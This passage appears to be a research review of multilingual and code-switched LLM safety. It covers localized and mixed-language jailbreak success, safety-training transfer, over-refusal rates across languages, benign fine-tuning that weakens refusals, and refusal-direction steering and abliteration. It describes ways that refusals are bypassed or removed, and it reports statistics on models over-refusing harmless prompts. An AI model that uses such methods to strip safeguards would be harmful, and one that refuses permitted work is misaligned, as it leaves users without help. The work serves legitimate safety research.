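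To add local content, Neuwinger and colleagues had a model list groups, events and institutions for each language and put suitable ones into the gaps in their templates. On HarmBench, these localized prompts lowered attack success for five of seven leading models and raised it for the other two. When the wording around the gap stayed the same, local and generic phrases succeeded about equally often, but fewer than half of the requests that drew an unsafe answer with at least one kind of phrase did so with both.

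A test with only translated prompts could therefore get the overall rate about right and still miss many specific failures. This limitation applies to CSRT, whose requests are translated from English, and to the parts of *BanglaShield*'s data that come from translated collections. Mixing languages in a translated request does not add local content. Local content does not change everything, though, since *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reports that literal and localized prompts in the same language have very similar representations.

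### Training on general harms and testing on local ones

Aakanksha and colleagues came closest to holding out a kind of harm from the training data. Native speakers labelled each prompt as global, if people anywhere would see the harm, or local, if the harm depends on cultural or historical context. About two-thirds of the 7,419 prompts were global.

For training, the researchers sampled 50 global and 50 local prompts in each language and had a model write many variations of them. They trained Aya 23 8B, a multilingual model from Cohere, on global harms only, local harms only, or both. Safety examples made up 15% of the training data, and the rest was general. The experiment used six languages (English, French, Spanish, Hindi, Russian and Arabic) and did not deliberately mix them.

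The table gives the percentage of harmful replies, as judged by GPT-4. The figures for the untrained model are calculated from the published reductions.

| Training data | Method | Local harms | Global harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 26.3 | 36.1 |
| Global only | Supervised | 11.4 | 12.7 |
| Local only | Supervised | 10.9 | 11.0 |
| Both | Supervised | 10.5 | 12.6 |
| Global only | Supervised, then DPO | 10.7 | 12.2 |
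| Local only | Supervised, then DPO | 7.6 | 8.0 |
| Both | Supervised, then DPO | 10.6 | 12.9 |

Training on global harms alone removed more than half of the harmful replies to local prompts. After supervised training, it did 0.5 points worse on these prompts than training on local harms, a difference within sampling error.

After DPO, the model trained only on local harms did best on both the local and global tests, beating the model trained on global harms even on the global test. The researchers call this surprising. One possible reason is that local examples are harder to recognize from obvious words, so a model has to learn more from them. The difference might also be due to chance in the training runs.

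The transfer to local harms is less certain because GPT-4 judged the replies. In a sample of replies, native speakers rated 56.7% of the untrained model's replies harmful, while GPT-4 rated only 30.8% harmful. After supervised training, the figures were 25.6% and 11.2%, so both found a large reduction, of 55% and 64% respectively. But Aakanksha and colleagues say that GPT-4 may judge local content less accurately, and if it missed many local harms, the harm rates for that test are too low.

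The "global" and "local" categories differ mainly in who is targeted, not in the kind of harm. A model trained on examples of prejudice against groups known worldwide has already been trained on prejudice, even if none of the examples mention the Badjao. The experiment therefore supports transfer from familiar targets to unfamiliar ones, within roughly the same kinds of harm.

### Leaving out a whole category

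No published experiment appears to have trained a chat model on mixed-language refusals while leaving out an entire category, such as fraud or weapons. Research on how refusal works inside models suggests that some of the benefit would carry over to the omitted category. RefusEU started with models that had lost most of their refusals, across 14 categories, after developers removed a single direction from the weights. That would be unlikely if each category had its own mechanism.

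Transfer may still be incomplete. *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety* (2026) describes signals for individual harm categories that remain after what each category shares with harm in general is removed. These remaining signals could trigger refusals by themselves, though how strongly varied among the three models tested. A model trained without examples from a category might learn to use the general signal in code-switched text but not the category's own signal.

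The weaknesses also differ by category. Past-tense versions got past refusals almost every time on requests about hacking and fraud, but less often on harassment and sexual content, perhaps because those requests contain more words that make the harm obvious. Mixing languages exposed different weaknesses in GPT-3.5 Turbo, mainly on hate speech and bias.

RefusEU's data could also be used to test this directly. A developer could leave one of the 14 categories out of a set of mixed Slovenian–English training prompts and compare the resulting model with one trained on all 14. Each category has only 100 test prompts per language, which is too few to detect even a drop in attack success rate from 20% to 10%. Training 14 models, each with a different category left out, would give 1,400 held-out prompts per language.

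The developer would also have to decide whether to remove the category from the mixed prompts only or from the English ones too. Removing it only from the mixed prompts matches the usual situation, in which a chat model already refuses fraud in English but the developer hasn't written mixed examples of it. Removing it from both better matches local harms, which may be missing from the safety data in every language.

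## What benign prompts in the training data do

In code-switched augmentation, the harmless prompts are meant to stop the model from treating mixed language as a sign of harm and to keep its answers useful to bilingual people. Nobody appears to have measured how well they do either when they mix two separate languages. The evidence comes mostly from prompts in a single language, and it also shows that harmless training data can weaken refusals.

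### A model that refuses every mixed prompt

Suppose a developer adds 1,000 mixed Korean–English prompts to a model's English safety data, all harmful and all paired with refusals. The model could fit these examples by refusing anything that mixes the two languages. That shortcut may be easier to learn than recognizing harm, because a change of alphabet is easier to detect than a harmful purpose.

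Without harmless mixed prompts, a model can reach a low training loss by refusing every mixed prompt. If each reply is treated as a choice between refusing and helping, a model that refuses every mixed prompt with probability 0.99 has a loss of −log 0.99, or about 0.01, on each of the 1,000 harmful prompts, so training has almost nothing left to correct. If the developer adds 1,000 harmless mixed prompts with helpful answers, the same model gives each helpful answer a probability of only 0.01, for a loss of about 4.6, and its average loss on mixed prompts rises to about 2.3. Refusing half the time at random would lower the average only to about 0.69. To get close to zero, the model has to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones.

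The proportion of harmless prompts also matters. With 100 harmless prompts alongside the 1,000 harmful ones, a model that couldn't tell them apart would do best by refusing with probability 0.91.

A test made only of harmful prompts can't reveal the problem. Here are invented results for two models.

| | Refuses all mixed prompts | Refuses selectively |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe replies to 100 harmful mixed prompts | 0 | 8 |
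| Refusals of 100 harmless mixed prompts | 100 | 4 |

The model that refuses everything gets a perfect score on the harmful prompts. If a service received 10,000 mixed messages a day, ten of them harmful, that model would also refuse all 9,990 harmless messages. The selective model would refuse about 400 of the harmless messages and give about one unsafe reply a day.

Real models have gone part of the way to this extreme. In both the past-tense and the Singlish experiments, over-refusal rose sharply when the training data contained fewer harmless examples.

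### Matched models, with and without safety data

If a safety-trained model gives poor answers in Thai, the cause could be the safety training or simply weak Thai. Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, tried to separate these causes by comparing pairs of models, one with safety training and one without. They asked both models harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process (a running program). GPT-5-mini then judged which answer was more useful. Their measure, Safety Cost, is the probability that the judge prefers the model without safety training in language *L*:

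$$\mathrm{Cost}_L = P(M_{\text{without}} \succ M_{\text{with}} \mid L)$$

A score of 50% means that the two models are equally useful.

For the most controlled comparison, the researchers trained two copies of Qwen3-8B-Base, a model with no instruction tuning, on the same 60,000 ordinary instructions, spread evenly over English, Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai. They then trained one copy on 20,000 more ordinary instructions in the same languages and the other on 20,000 English safety examples, which covered both refusing harmful requests and avoiding over-refusal. The example counts below are calculated from those shares.

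| Language | Examples, ordinary copy | Examples, safety copy | Safety Cost (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 13,300 | 30,000 | 57.9 |
| Chinese | 13,300 | 10,000 | 41.5 |
| Vietnamese | 13,300 | 10,000 | 43.8 |
| Arabic | 13,300 | 10,000 | 41.4 |
| Thai | 13,300 | 10,000 | 39.5 |
| Korean | 13,300 | 10,000 | Not measured |

Korean has no score because both copies often produced garbled Korean.

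Safety training made the model less useful in English, the language of the safety data, but not in the other four languages. Yoon and colleagues' explanation is that the model did not become more cautious outside English. If that were the whole explanation, scores in those languages would be near 50%. They are closer to 42%, which means the judge preferred the safety-trained copy. Some of the 20,000 English safety examples may have taught it to give fuller answers in general. The two copies also differ in how much English they saw, with one seeing over twice as much as the other. A cleaner comparison would have trained both on the same mix of languages.

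If safety training mainly makes a model more cautious in the language of the training data, then training on code-switched prompts could make it more cautious about them in particular. The evaluation included no code-switched prompts, so this is only a possibility.

### Over-refusal by language

Yoon and colleagues counted refusals in four released chat models rather than in their matched pair. The table gives the percentage of harmless prompts from OR-Bench-Hard that each model refused. The prompts in this set were chosen to be close to the border between harmless and harmful. Each figure covers 100 prompts, which GPT-4o translated from English. The table also includes French and Ukrainian, which are not among the six main languages, and the last column is the simple mean of the four models.

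| Language | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen 2.5 72B | Gemma 3 27B | Qwen 3 32B | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 10 | 12 | 22 | 17 | 15.3 |
| Thai | 7 | 16 | 41 | 10 | 18.5 |
| Korean | 11 | 25 | 33 | 9 | 19.5 |
| Chinese | 10 | 25 | 37 | 22 | 23.5 |
| Arabic | 14 | 25 | 46 | 14 | 24.8 |
| Vietnamese | 19 | 26 | 53 | 16 | 28.5 |
| French | 33 | 23 | 46 | 15 | 29.3 |
| Ukrainian | 19 | 39 | 52 | 9 | 29.8 |

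English has the lowest mean refusal rate on harmless prompts, but the models differ greatly. Gemma refused these prompts about twice as often in most other languages as in English, while Qwen 3 refused them less often in six of the seven other languages. The amount of text available in each language doesn't explain the order of the languages, since French has far more than Thai. After abliteration, which removes refusals, the same models refused at most 5% of the prompts in any language, so safety training accounts for most of these refusals.

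Qwen 3 refused only 9% of harmless Korean prompts, but this may be because its refusals were weaker in Korean. It also gave unsafe replies to 10.2% of the harmful Korean prompts in MultiJail, compared with 6.7% in English.

Some of the refusals are also defensible. For example, one "harmless" prompt asks for historical examples of homemade explosives and how people made them. The researchers count Llama's refusal as a loss of usefulness.

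The gaps between languages were much smaller on the easier prompts in XSTest, where the mean refusal rate ranged from 9.0% in Korean to 13.3% in Arabic, with English at 10.5%. A developer who tested mixed prompts using only easy questions could therefore miss a problem that appears on borderline ones.

### Keeping answers useful

Safety training can make a model less useful even if it still answers every harmless prompt. On XSTest and the easier version of OR-Bench, refusals explained little of the Safety Cost in the released models. When both the safety-trained model and its abliterated copy answered, the judge usually preferred one answer because it gave more practical steps or covered more of the question. In one pair about testing security cameras, the judge slightly preferred the abliterated copy's list of 14 checks to the safety-trained model's list of 10.

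On average, Safety Cost in the other five main languages was 19.3 points higher than in English for Gemma 3, 10.9 points higher for Qwen 2.5, almost the same for Llama 3.3, and 10.3 points lower for Qwen 3. It was clearly higher outside English for only two of the four models, although Yoon and colleagues say it is consistently higher for people who use other languages. Even for Gemma 3, the judge on average preferred the released model to the abliterated copy in all six languages, but by a smaller margin outside English.

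Two checks support a real effect for Gemma and Qwen 2.5. When the researchers compared only answers of similar length, the gaps shrank to 13.3 and 8.0 points. On 300 ordinary instructions with no dangerous-sounding words, the gaps shrank to 6.2 points and zero. The loss therefore appears mainly on prompts that trigger cautious responses.

In a code-switched augmentation, the answers paired with harmless prompts matter as well as the prompts. If a developer pairs harmless mixed-language prompts with short, guarded answers, the model may learn to answer bilingual people that way. One way to avoid this is to use the model's own earlier replies, as the Singlish researchers did, provided those replies were good.

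### Matched prompts did not prevent over-refusal

Neuwinger and colleagues used matched prompts on the largest scale so far. They filled the same templates with harmful and harmless phrases and wrote each prompt in a single language. About one in ten of the harmless prompts built from their training collection were still sensitive enough to need an answer that helps but withholds some details. The researchers kept these prompts for training but left them out of the over-refusal test.

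The table shows their models' over-refusal rates, in percent, on OR-Bench and on a set of harmless prompts built from held-out templates in 60 languages.

| Model | Test | Before | After supervised training | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | Matched prompts | 10.3 | 13.4 | 6.3 |
| | OR-Bench | 82.6 | 27.4 | 34.6 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | Matched prompts | 23.2 | 13.5 | 6.0 |
| | OR-Bench | 83.2 | 45.6 | 38.4 |
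| Llama 3.1 8B | Matched prompts | 4.5 | 14.1 | 5.3 |
| | OR-Bench | 4.6 | 35.7 | 24.8 |
| Olmo 3 7B | Matched prompts | 2.7 | 28.4 | 19.8 |
| | OR-Bench | 52.5 | 26.4 | 49.8 |

Supervised training raised over-refusal on the matched prompts for three of the four models, even though the training data contained many harmless prompts of the same kind. DPO then lowered it for all four. Harmless examples therefore reduce the risk of over-refusal but do not eliminate it, and the training method also affects it.

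Llama's over-refusal barely changed on the matched prompts, but it rose from 4.6% to 24.8% on OR-Bench. The model may have learned to answer harmless prompts that resemble the training templates while becoming more cautious about others. Some of the rise may be appropriate, because a judge model classified about 20% of the OR-Bench prompts as harmful. A developer who trained and tested on mixed prompts from the same generator could miss a similar increase in over-refusal.

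### When harmless data weakens refusals

Fine-tuning on harmless text can make a model more likely to comply with harmful requests, because it changes the same weights that produce refusals. Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues measured this effect in nine languages in *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* (2026). They generated 1,000 harmless English prompts with answers and translated them into Chinese, Danish, Greek, Hindi, Irish, Portuguese, Spanish and Tagalog. They fine-tuned six small models on one language at a time with LoRA, running each setup three times. Then they tested each model on 440 harmful prompts, in English and in its fine-tuning language.

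After one pass through the Portuguese examples, Gemma 3 4B complied with four times as many harmful prompts in Portuguese as before. Training the same model on English examples barely changed its compliance in English. A developer who looked only at the English results would have concluded the data was safe.

The direction of the effect varied. The next table gives the compliance rate on harmful prompts when the training and test languages were the same. The "gentle" and "strong" columns differ in how much weight the researchers gave the LoRA changes.

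| Model | Language | Before (%) | Gentle (%) | Strong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | Portuguese | 17.7 | 42.5 | 60.3 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Hindi | 16.6 | 43.3 | 42.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Portuguese | 13.2 | 25.9 | 25.8 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Hindi | 23.0 | 25.3 | 13.7 |
| Qwen 3 0.6B | Portuguese | 65.7 | 47.9 | 43.0 |
| Qwen 3 0.6B | Hindi | 42.3 | 12.6 | 4.8 |

Gemma became much less safe, while Qwen complied with fewer harmful requests. Qwen probably did not become safer, because it also complied with fewer harmless English requests after training. Hawkins and colleagues suspect it was losing ability in general.

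Neither general knowledge scores nor the size of the shift inside the models predicted these changes. The researchers measured how far training moved the internal direction that separates harmful from harmless prompts. English examples moved it the most in five of the six models, yet those models often stayed closest to their original behaviour on harmful English prompts. For the two Llama models, the smallest movements went with the largest rises in compliance. A developer therefore has to test the finished model in every language that matters.

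The experiment tested only models with at most 4 billion parameters, and a smaller follow-up on models of 8 to 14 billion covered only English and Hindi. The follow-up found the same split, with more compliance from Llama in English and less from Qwen. The Irish results are less reliable, because native speakers judged 17% of a sample of the Irish training translations inaccurate, against at most 2% in any other language.

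Upadhayay and Behzadan (2025), in *Tongue-Tied*, found a similar weakness after fine-tuning a Llama 3 model on harmless instructions in Newari. The model barely knew the language, which a small population in Nepal speaks. After fine-tuning, it gave unsafe replies to about a third of harmful English prompts and to an even larger share of Newari ones. They published no matching figures for the model before fine-tuning, so it is unclear how much the training weakened its safety. Adding harmless translations between English and Newari to the training data made unsafe replies in English more common.

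That last result is a reason for care with mixed data, which also puts two languages into one example. But the closest evidence on mixed text comes from the Korean–English curriculum, where continued pretraining on mixed text left the model about as safe as continued pretraining on unmixed text. Neither experiment trained a chat model on harmless mixed prompts and answers, which the benign half of an augmentation would contain.

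### Building and testing the benign half

Each language mix in the augmentation needs its own matched prompts. Here is one Korean–English pair.

| Mixed prompt | Meaning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 할머니가 bank password를 보내도록 속이는 message를 써 주세요. | Write a message that tricks my grandmother into sending her bank password. | Refusal |
| 할머니가 bank password를 바꾸도록 권하는 message를 써 주세요. | Write a message that encourages my grandmother to change her bank password. | Helpful answer |

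The two prompts have the same Korean grammar and English words and differ only in the two Korean words that carry the intent, so a model can't infer the right response from the mixing style. If the harmful prompts came from GPT-4o and the harmless ones from real bilingual chats, a model might learn to choose its response by recognizing GPT-4o's style of mixing. The harmful and harmless prompts should therefore come from the same generator and use each language for the same parts of the sentence.

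Fine-tuning on harmless data can make a model more or less safe, so comparing the augmented model with the original doesn't isolate the effect of the refusals. That requires a benign-only control, a third copy trained only on harmless mixed prompts. Suppose the original model gives unsafe replies to 20% of harmful mixed prompts and the augmented model to 10%. If the control's rate is 35%, the harmless data raised the rate by 15 points and the refusals lowered it by 25. If the control's rate is 12%, the harmless data lowered the rate by eight points and the refusals lowered it by only two more.

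All copies of the model should be trained on the same number of examples in the same languages, unlike the matched pair in Yoon and colleagues' experiment. They should also use the same LoRA settings, because when the Cohere Labs team fine-tuned Tiny Aya on harmful data, the harm rate rose sharply after 50 examples at one setting and stayed much lower at another.

**Over-refusal on mixed prompts.** No published over-refusal test for chat models appears to mix two separate languages. The Singlish experiment comes closest, with its harmless forum posts. *TukaBench* (Akinode, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for seven African languages, has most of the material for such a test. For six of the languages, a model wrote versions of 343 harmful prompts that mix the language with English, and people corrected them. The benchmark also has 100 harmless prompts translated into all seven languages,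 but no mixed versions of them. One harmless prompt asks for a guide to getting an edge in online exams, and its harmful counterpart asks for a guide to cheating in them. Mixing the harmless prompts in the same way would produce the missing test.

It would need more than 100 prompts, though, because reliably detecting a rise in over-refusal from 5% to 10% takes about 430 harmless prompts per model, by the method used earlier for the curriculum experiment. The prompts should include ordinary requests, such as one for a restaurant recommendation, to test whether the model treats mixing as suspicious in itself. They should also include questions that merely sound dangerous, because Gemma and Qwen 2.5 lost the most usefulness on those outside English. Asking the same questions in each language alone would show how much of any over-refusal comes from the mixing.

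## Refusing without understanding, and understanding without refusing

In a lower-resource language, a refusal rate can mislead in either direction. A model with little ability in the language may give no harmful help because it can't give any help, which will look like safety in a simple count. A model with more ability may distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones internally and still answer both. Adding mixed-language refusals to the training data might solve one of these problems without solving the other.

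The experiments on this question include one fine-tuning experiment in Hausa, two tests of existing models on mixed prompts, and several studies that measured or changed the activity inside models. None of them trained a chat model on mixed-language refusals.

### A perfect refusal rate in Hausa

*Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* tested the chat model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 500 harmful and 200 harmless Hausa prompts, with Google's Gemini grading every reply. Before any extra training, the model had a refusal rate of 100% on the harmful prompts, but Gemini rated 96.2% of these replies low quality and only 0.4% high quality.

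Some of them weren't refusals. Gemini had to label a reply safe if it declined the request or gave harmless information, and the researchers reported the share of safe labels as the refusal rate. For example, when a prompt asked how to steal candles from a shop, the model wrote a garbled description of the shop. The 100% refusal rate means only that the model never gave help that Gemini classified as harmful.

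The model also did badly on harmless prompts. The researchers describe it as unhelpful 74.4% of the time, but that figure is 100 minus a helpfulness score that gives half credit for partial answers. The share of harmless prompts that got no useful answer could therefore be anywhere from 49% to 74%. When asked what *dahu* is (a Hausa food made from millet), the model replied in Chinese.

The researchers then fine-tuned the model on Hausa translations of an English safety dataset. People corrected 3,000 of the translations by hand ("gold"), and 7,000 came straight from Google Translate ("silver"). The data did not deliberately mix languages. Every version of the model kept the perfect refusal rate, so the table gives only the other measures, each scored out of 100.

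| Training | Harmless prompts refused | Helpfulness on harmless prompts | Quality of replies to harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6 | 25.6 | 2.1 |
| Supervised, gold | 40.5 | 18.0 | 23.8 |
| Supervised, gold and silver | 24.5 | 26.0 | 35.0 |
| Supervised, then DPO, gold | 11.0 | 25.5 | 2.3 |
| Supervised, then DPO, gold and silver | 11.0 | 23.5 | 3.6 |

Supervised training made the refusals more readable, and the rough silver translations helped. But the helpfulness score never rose meaningfully above its starting point, and even that score may overstate how helpful the answers were. For example, after supervised training on both sets, the model answered the question about *dahu* in fluent Hausa and described it as an organization that looks after animals. Gemini rated this answer helpful and high quality.

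Over-refusal fell after DPO, but this may be because DPO undid most of what supervised training had taught the model. On all three measures, both DPO models are within about two points of the model before any training, and in the published examples their replies are nearly as incoherent as the original model's. The researchers concluded instead that DPO taught the model when to refuse.

Anyone who reuses this grading method for mixed prompts would have to change it, because it had Gemini mark down replies that switch into English unnecessarily, and a bilingual user may want a mixed reply.

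### What mixing in English does to off-target replies

Akinode and colleagues avoided the Hausa study's ambiguity by sorting replies to harmful prompts into harmful answers, refusals and deflections (irrelevant, incomplete or evasive replies). They compared 16 models in English and six African languages. On average, refusals fell from 78% in English to about 63% in the African languages, but harmful answers rose by only one or two points, to 17%. Deflections accounted for most of the drop in refusals, rising from 6% to 20%.

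The same happened with harmless prompts. Across the eight models with published results, deflections rose from about 13% in English to 28% in the African languages, while refusals fell from 48% to 40%. Weak language skill is the more likely cause, because safety training can't explain why a model gives more irrelevant answers to harmless questions.

The researchers then mixed English into 343 of the harmful prompts. For six of the 12 models that have complete results, the table gives the percentage of replies of each kind before and after the mixing, averaged over six languages.

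| Model | Harmful | Deflected | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 25.9 → 24.2 | 21.6 → 13.0 | 52.5 → 62.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 12.8 → 10.4 | 12.1 → 7.0 | 75.1 → 82.6 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 18.5 → 19.2 | 26.2 → 17.1 | 55.3 → 63.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.7 → 26.8 | 59.9 → 9.0 | 37.4 → 64.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.6 → 14.3 | 12.6 → 36.9 | 73.8 → 48.8 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 8.4 → 4.8 | 20.0 → 40.9 | 71.6 → 54.3 |

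Mixing in English reduced deflections in 10 of the 12 models, so the English words probably helped them understand the request. Deflections rose by more than 20 points in Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen 3.5 27B. Attack success changed by less than four points in every model except Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The results for Gemini 3.1 Pro show most clearly why attack success shouldn't be relied on alone. On prompts written in one African language, it gave harmful answers only 2.7% of the time, the lowest rate in the table. When the researchers mixed in English, its deflections fell by 51 points, while harmful answers rose by 24 and refusals by 27. Much of its apparent safety therefore disappeared once it engaged with the request. But not all of its deflections were misunderstandings, since it also deflected 22% of the English prompts.

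GPT-4.1 assigned these labels, and its reliability also varied by language. It agreed with the majority of three native speakers on 65% of replies overall, ranging from 80% in Swahili to 57% in Amharic. The speakers judged about a third of a sample of replies harmful, while GPT-4.1 judged an average of 18% harmful for the same five models on the full set of African-language prompts. The two sets of prompts differ, but the gap suggests that GPT-4.1 missed some harmful replies.

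The 96% "safe" score in the Cohere Labs test of Tiny Aya obscured the same kind of risk, because it combined 66% real refusals with about 30% confused replies. As the model improved, the harm rate would stay at about 4% if all the confused replies became refusals, but would reach 34% if they all became harmful answers. The team says it can't predict which will happen.

Fine-tuning can enlarge this uncertain group. When the volunteers fine-tuned Tiny Aya on harmful English data, about 44–45% of its replies were confused. A developer who measured only harmful answers after fine-tuning would have underestimated how much the model had changed. CSRT's comprehension score gives full marks to bare refusals, so it wouldn't reveal confusion behind a refusal.

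### A harm signal that doesn't reach refusal

Researchers can also look for understanding inside the model, using the refusal direction that the stripped models in the RefusEU experiment had lost. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared this direction across 14 languages. Removing the English direction made models comply with far more harmful prompts in every language, and removing directions taken from German, Chinese or Thai had about the same effect.

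Wang and colleagues attributed weak refusals outside English to a failure to recognize harm, arguing that the model's internal representations of harmful and harmless prompts are closer together, which weakens the refusal signal. Refusal was weakest in Yoruba, where three models failed to refuse 57% to 83% of harmful prompts.

Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) disputed that explanation in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*. They extended the same prompts to 23 languages and grouped the languages by their share of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages. Three models refused 87.9% of harmful prompts in the ten high-resource languages and 78.9% in the seven medium-resource ones, which include Korean. In the six low-resource languages (Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba), the models refused only 43.9% of harmful prompts and refused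 9.8% of harmless ones.

To test recognition, the researchers computed a harm score for each prompt:

$$s(x)=h(x)\cdot v,\qquad v=\frac{\mu_{\text{harmful}}-\mu_{\text{harmless}}}{\lVert\mu_{\text{harmful}}-\mu_{\text{harmless}}\rVert}$$

Here *h(x)* is the model's internal activity at the end of the prompt, and each μ is the average activity over harmful or harmless prompts in the high-resource languages. A prompt scores high if it resembles the harmful prompts. In most languages, a harmful prompt scored higher than a harmless one more than 85% of the time, often even where the model rarely refused.

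The scores were lower overall in the low-resource languages. Suppose, with invented numbers, that harmful English prompts score about 10, harmless ones score about 2, and the model tends to refuse above 6. If harmful Swahili prompts score about 5 and harmless ones about 1, the score still separates them, but the model would tend to answer both. With a cutoff of 3 for Swahili, it would tend to refuse only the harmful ones.

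High separation is limited evidence of understanding, because the harmful and harmless prompts come from different collections. The harmless ones are general instructions, so a model could tell the groups apart by topic without understanding the requests. Some harmful words, such as *heroin*, are also nearly the same across languages. The researchers' classifier, built on Gemma's scores, did perform well on two other safety tests, with balanced accuracy (the average of the rates for harmful and harmless prompts) of 0.93 and 0.90, where guessing would give 0.5. A harder test would use harmful and harmless prompts matched by topic, such as TukaBench's prompts about cheating in an exam and getting an edge in one.

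### Recalibrating with 32 examples per class

Aziz and colleagues used the harm signal to restore refusals without changing the model's weights:

1. They computed a harm direction for each of the ten high-resource languages and combined them into ten axes.
2. They trained a small classifier on the positions of prompts along those axes. The training data included 200 harmful and 200 harmless prompts from each high-resource language, plus 32 of each from the target language.
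3. For each new prompt, the classifier chose between two changes to the model's activity. If it labelled the prompt harmful, the researchers added the shared harm direction, which pushes the model towards refusing. If it labelled the prompt harmless, they removed that direction.

The table gives the percentage of prompts each model refused, averaged over the six low-resource languages. The middle column shows the effect of using no target-language examples.

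| Model | Harmful, before | Harmful, high-resource data only | Harmful, with 32 per class | Harmless, before | Harmless, with 32 per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 28.8 | 55.1 | 62.7 | 13.5 | 20.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 70.3 | 84.3 | 90.8 | 10.1 | 11.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.5 | 24.3 | 48.0 | 5.9 | 6.5 |
| Mean | 43.9 | 54.5 | 67.2 | 9.8 | 12.7 |

With 32 examples per class, the method closed about half of the gap between low- and high-resource languages, and accuracy on a multilingual knowledge exam hardly changed. *Latent Space Refusal Anchoring for Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) similarly steers models along the English refusal direction in African languages such as Yoruba, also without retraining.

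Recalibration doesn't fix every failure. In Gemma, 93.7% of the remaining failures happened because the classifier labelled a harmful prompt harmless, which better calibration might correct. In Qwen, 67.8% happened even though the classifier had correctly detected harm and the researchers had added the direction to push the model towards refusal.

Qwen also has both problems in a single language, Yoruba. Before recalibration, it refused 43.5% of harmful prompts and 39.8% of harmless ones, so its refusals were almost unrelated to harm. Afterwards, it refused 87.2% of harmful prompts, but also 48.6% of harmless ones.

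These experiments counted only whether a model refused. A reply that wasn't a refusal could be dangerous instructions or an irrelevant paragraph, and in TukaBench most of the refusals lost outside English had become deflections. The fall in refusals from 87.9% to 43.9% therefore doesn't mean that harmful answers rose by 44 points. The choice of judge also matters. For Gemma on harmful Yoruba prompts from the same collection, Aziz and colleagues report 66.6% refusals, while Wang and colleagues' compliance figure implies 43.4%. Wang and colleagues translated the replies into English and used a different judge.

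### The English signal in four African languages

In *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, researchers reached a bleaker conclusion. They translated an English set of harmful questions into Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili, had native speakers correct the translations, and called the result LoDNA. They then measured how much of a model's English refusal direction reappears in each language:

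$$R=100\times\frac{r_{\text{en}}\cdot r_{\ell}}{r_{\text{en}}\cdot r_{\text{en}}}$$

The vector *r*_en is the average activity on harmful English prompts minus the average on safe English prompts, and *r*_ℓ is the same difference in the other language. A result of 100 means the full English signal is present, zero means the two differences are unrelated, and a negative number means they point in partly opposite directions. The table covers the directly translated prompts.

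| English signal retained (%) | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic | 2.1 | −7.4 | −1.2 |
| Hausa | −0.6 | −1.6 | 1.0 |
| Swahili | −7.4 | 27.3 | −1.1 |
| Twi | 3.7 | 5.8 | 8.6 |

Only Swahili in Llama kept more than 10%. The researchers conclude that English safety training doesn't reliably carry over to these languages inside the model.

The safe prompts are the weak point of this method. The English ones came from a prompt-safety collection, the Twi ones from a corpus of English–Twi parallel text, and the other three sets from multilingual instruction data. Subtracting the safe average from the harmful average therefore removes different things in Twi and in English. The results could be low because the safe texts differ, even if the models recognize harm similarly in both languages.

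The same choice probably also inflates the close similarity the study found between translated and culturally adapted prompts. For each language, the researchers subtracted the same safe average from both, which makes the two differences look more alike.

The researchers think models often encode a prompt's meaning without passing it to the mechanism that triggers refusal, which is close to Aziz and colleagues' view. Their main example is a Swahili request for a buyer of stolen goods. Mistral promised to find one and then listed only the word for "goods". The researchers write in the main text that the model clearly understood the request, but in their note beside the example they write that its understanding was limited.

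They also estimated the probability that a model would begin its reply with a standard refusal phrase, which averaged about 1%. The published figures include no English rate for comparison, and the measure misses refusals that are worded differently or written in an unexpected language.

### Bashkir, Tajik and Belarusian

Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, tested Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on the same kind of prompts as Wang and colleagues, in three languages they had left out. The table gives the percentage of harmful prompts the model did not refuse, before and after Ivanova added the English refusal direction to its activity. The last column is a silhouette score, which measures how cleanly harmful and harmless prompts form two clusters. A score near 0 means the clusters overlap, and 1 means they are perfectly separate.

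| Language | Not refused (%) | Not refused with English direction added (%) | Silhouette score |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4.9 | – | 0.356 |
| Belarusian | 24.7 | 1 | 0.169 |
| Yoruba | 61.5 | – | 0.085 |
| Tajik | 92.0 | 43 | 0.065 |
| Bashkir | 87.9 | 41 | 0.046 |

Belarusian, which is closely related to Russian, behaved much like English. In Tajik and Bashkir, the English direction restored refusals on about half of the prompts. Directions computed from Tajik or Bashkir prompts had no reliable effect in any language, including their own.

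Examining only one layer of a model may also be a mistake. Ivanova extracted the English direction at layer 30, but the Bashkir direction aligned best with the English one around layers 35 to 40, and the Tajik direction around layers 20 to 25.

Translation errors could also explain part of the Bashkir result. The prompts came from Google's translator, and Ivanova, who lacked native-level Bashkir, checked them using Russian, Turkish and Farsi. If the translator garbled a harmful prompt, a model had less reason to refuse it.

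### Where the studies disagree

These studies conflict partly because they measure different things. LoDNA compares the size of the harm signal with its size in English, while Aziz and colleagues tested whether the signal ranks prompts correctly within a language. Suppose harmful English prompts score 10 points above harmless ones on the English direction, while harmful Hausa prompts score between 2.4 and 2.8 and harmless ones between 2.0 and 2.2. The Hausa gap is about half a point, only 5% of the English gap, but a cutoff of 2.3 still separates all the harmful Hausa prompts from the harmless ones.

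The silhouette scores are also consistent with the good ranking. They reflect overall distances between prompts, so two groups can overlap in most respects and still separate along one useful direction.

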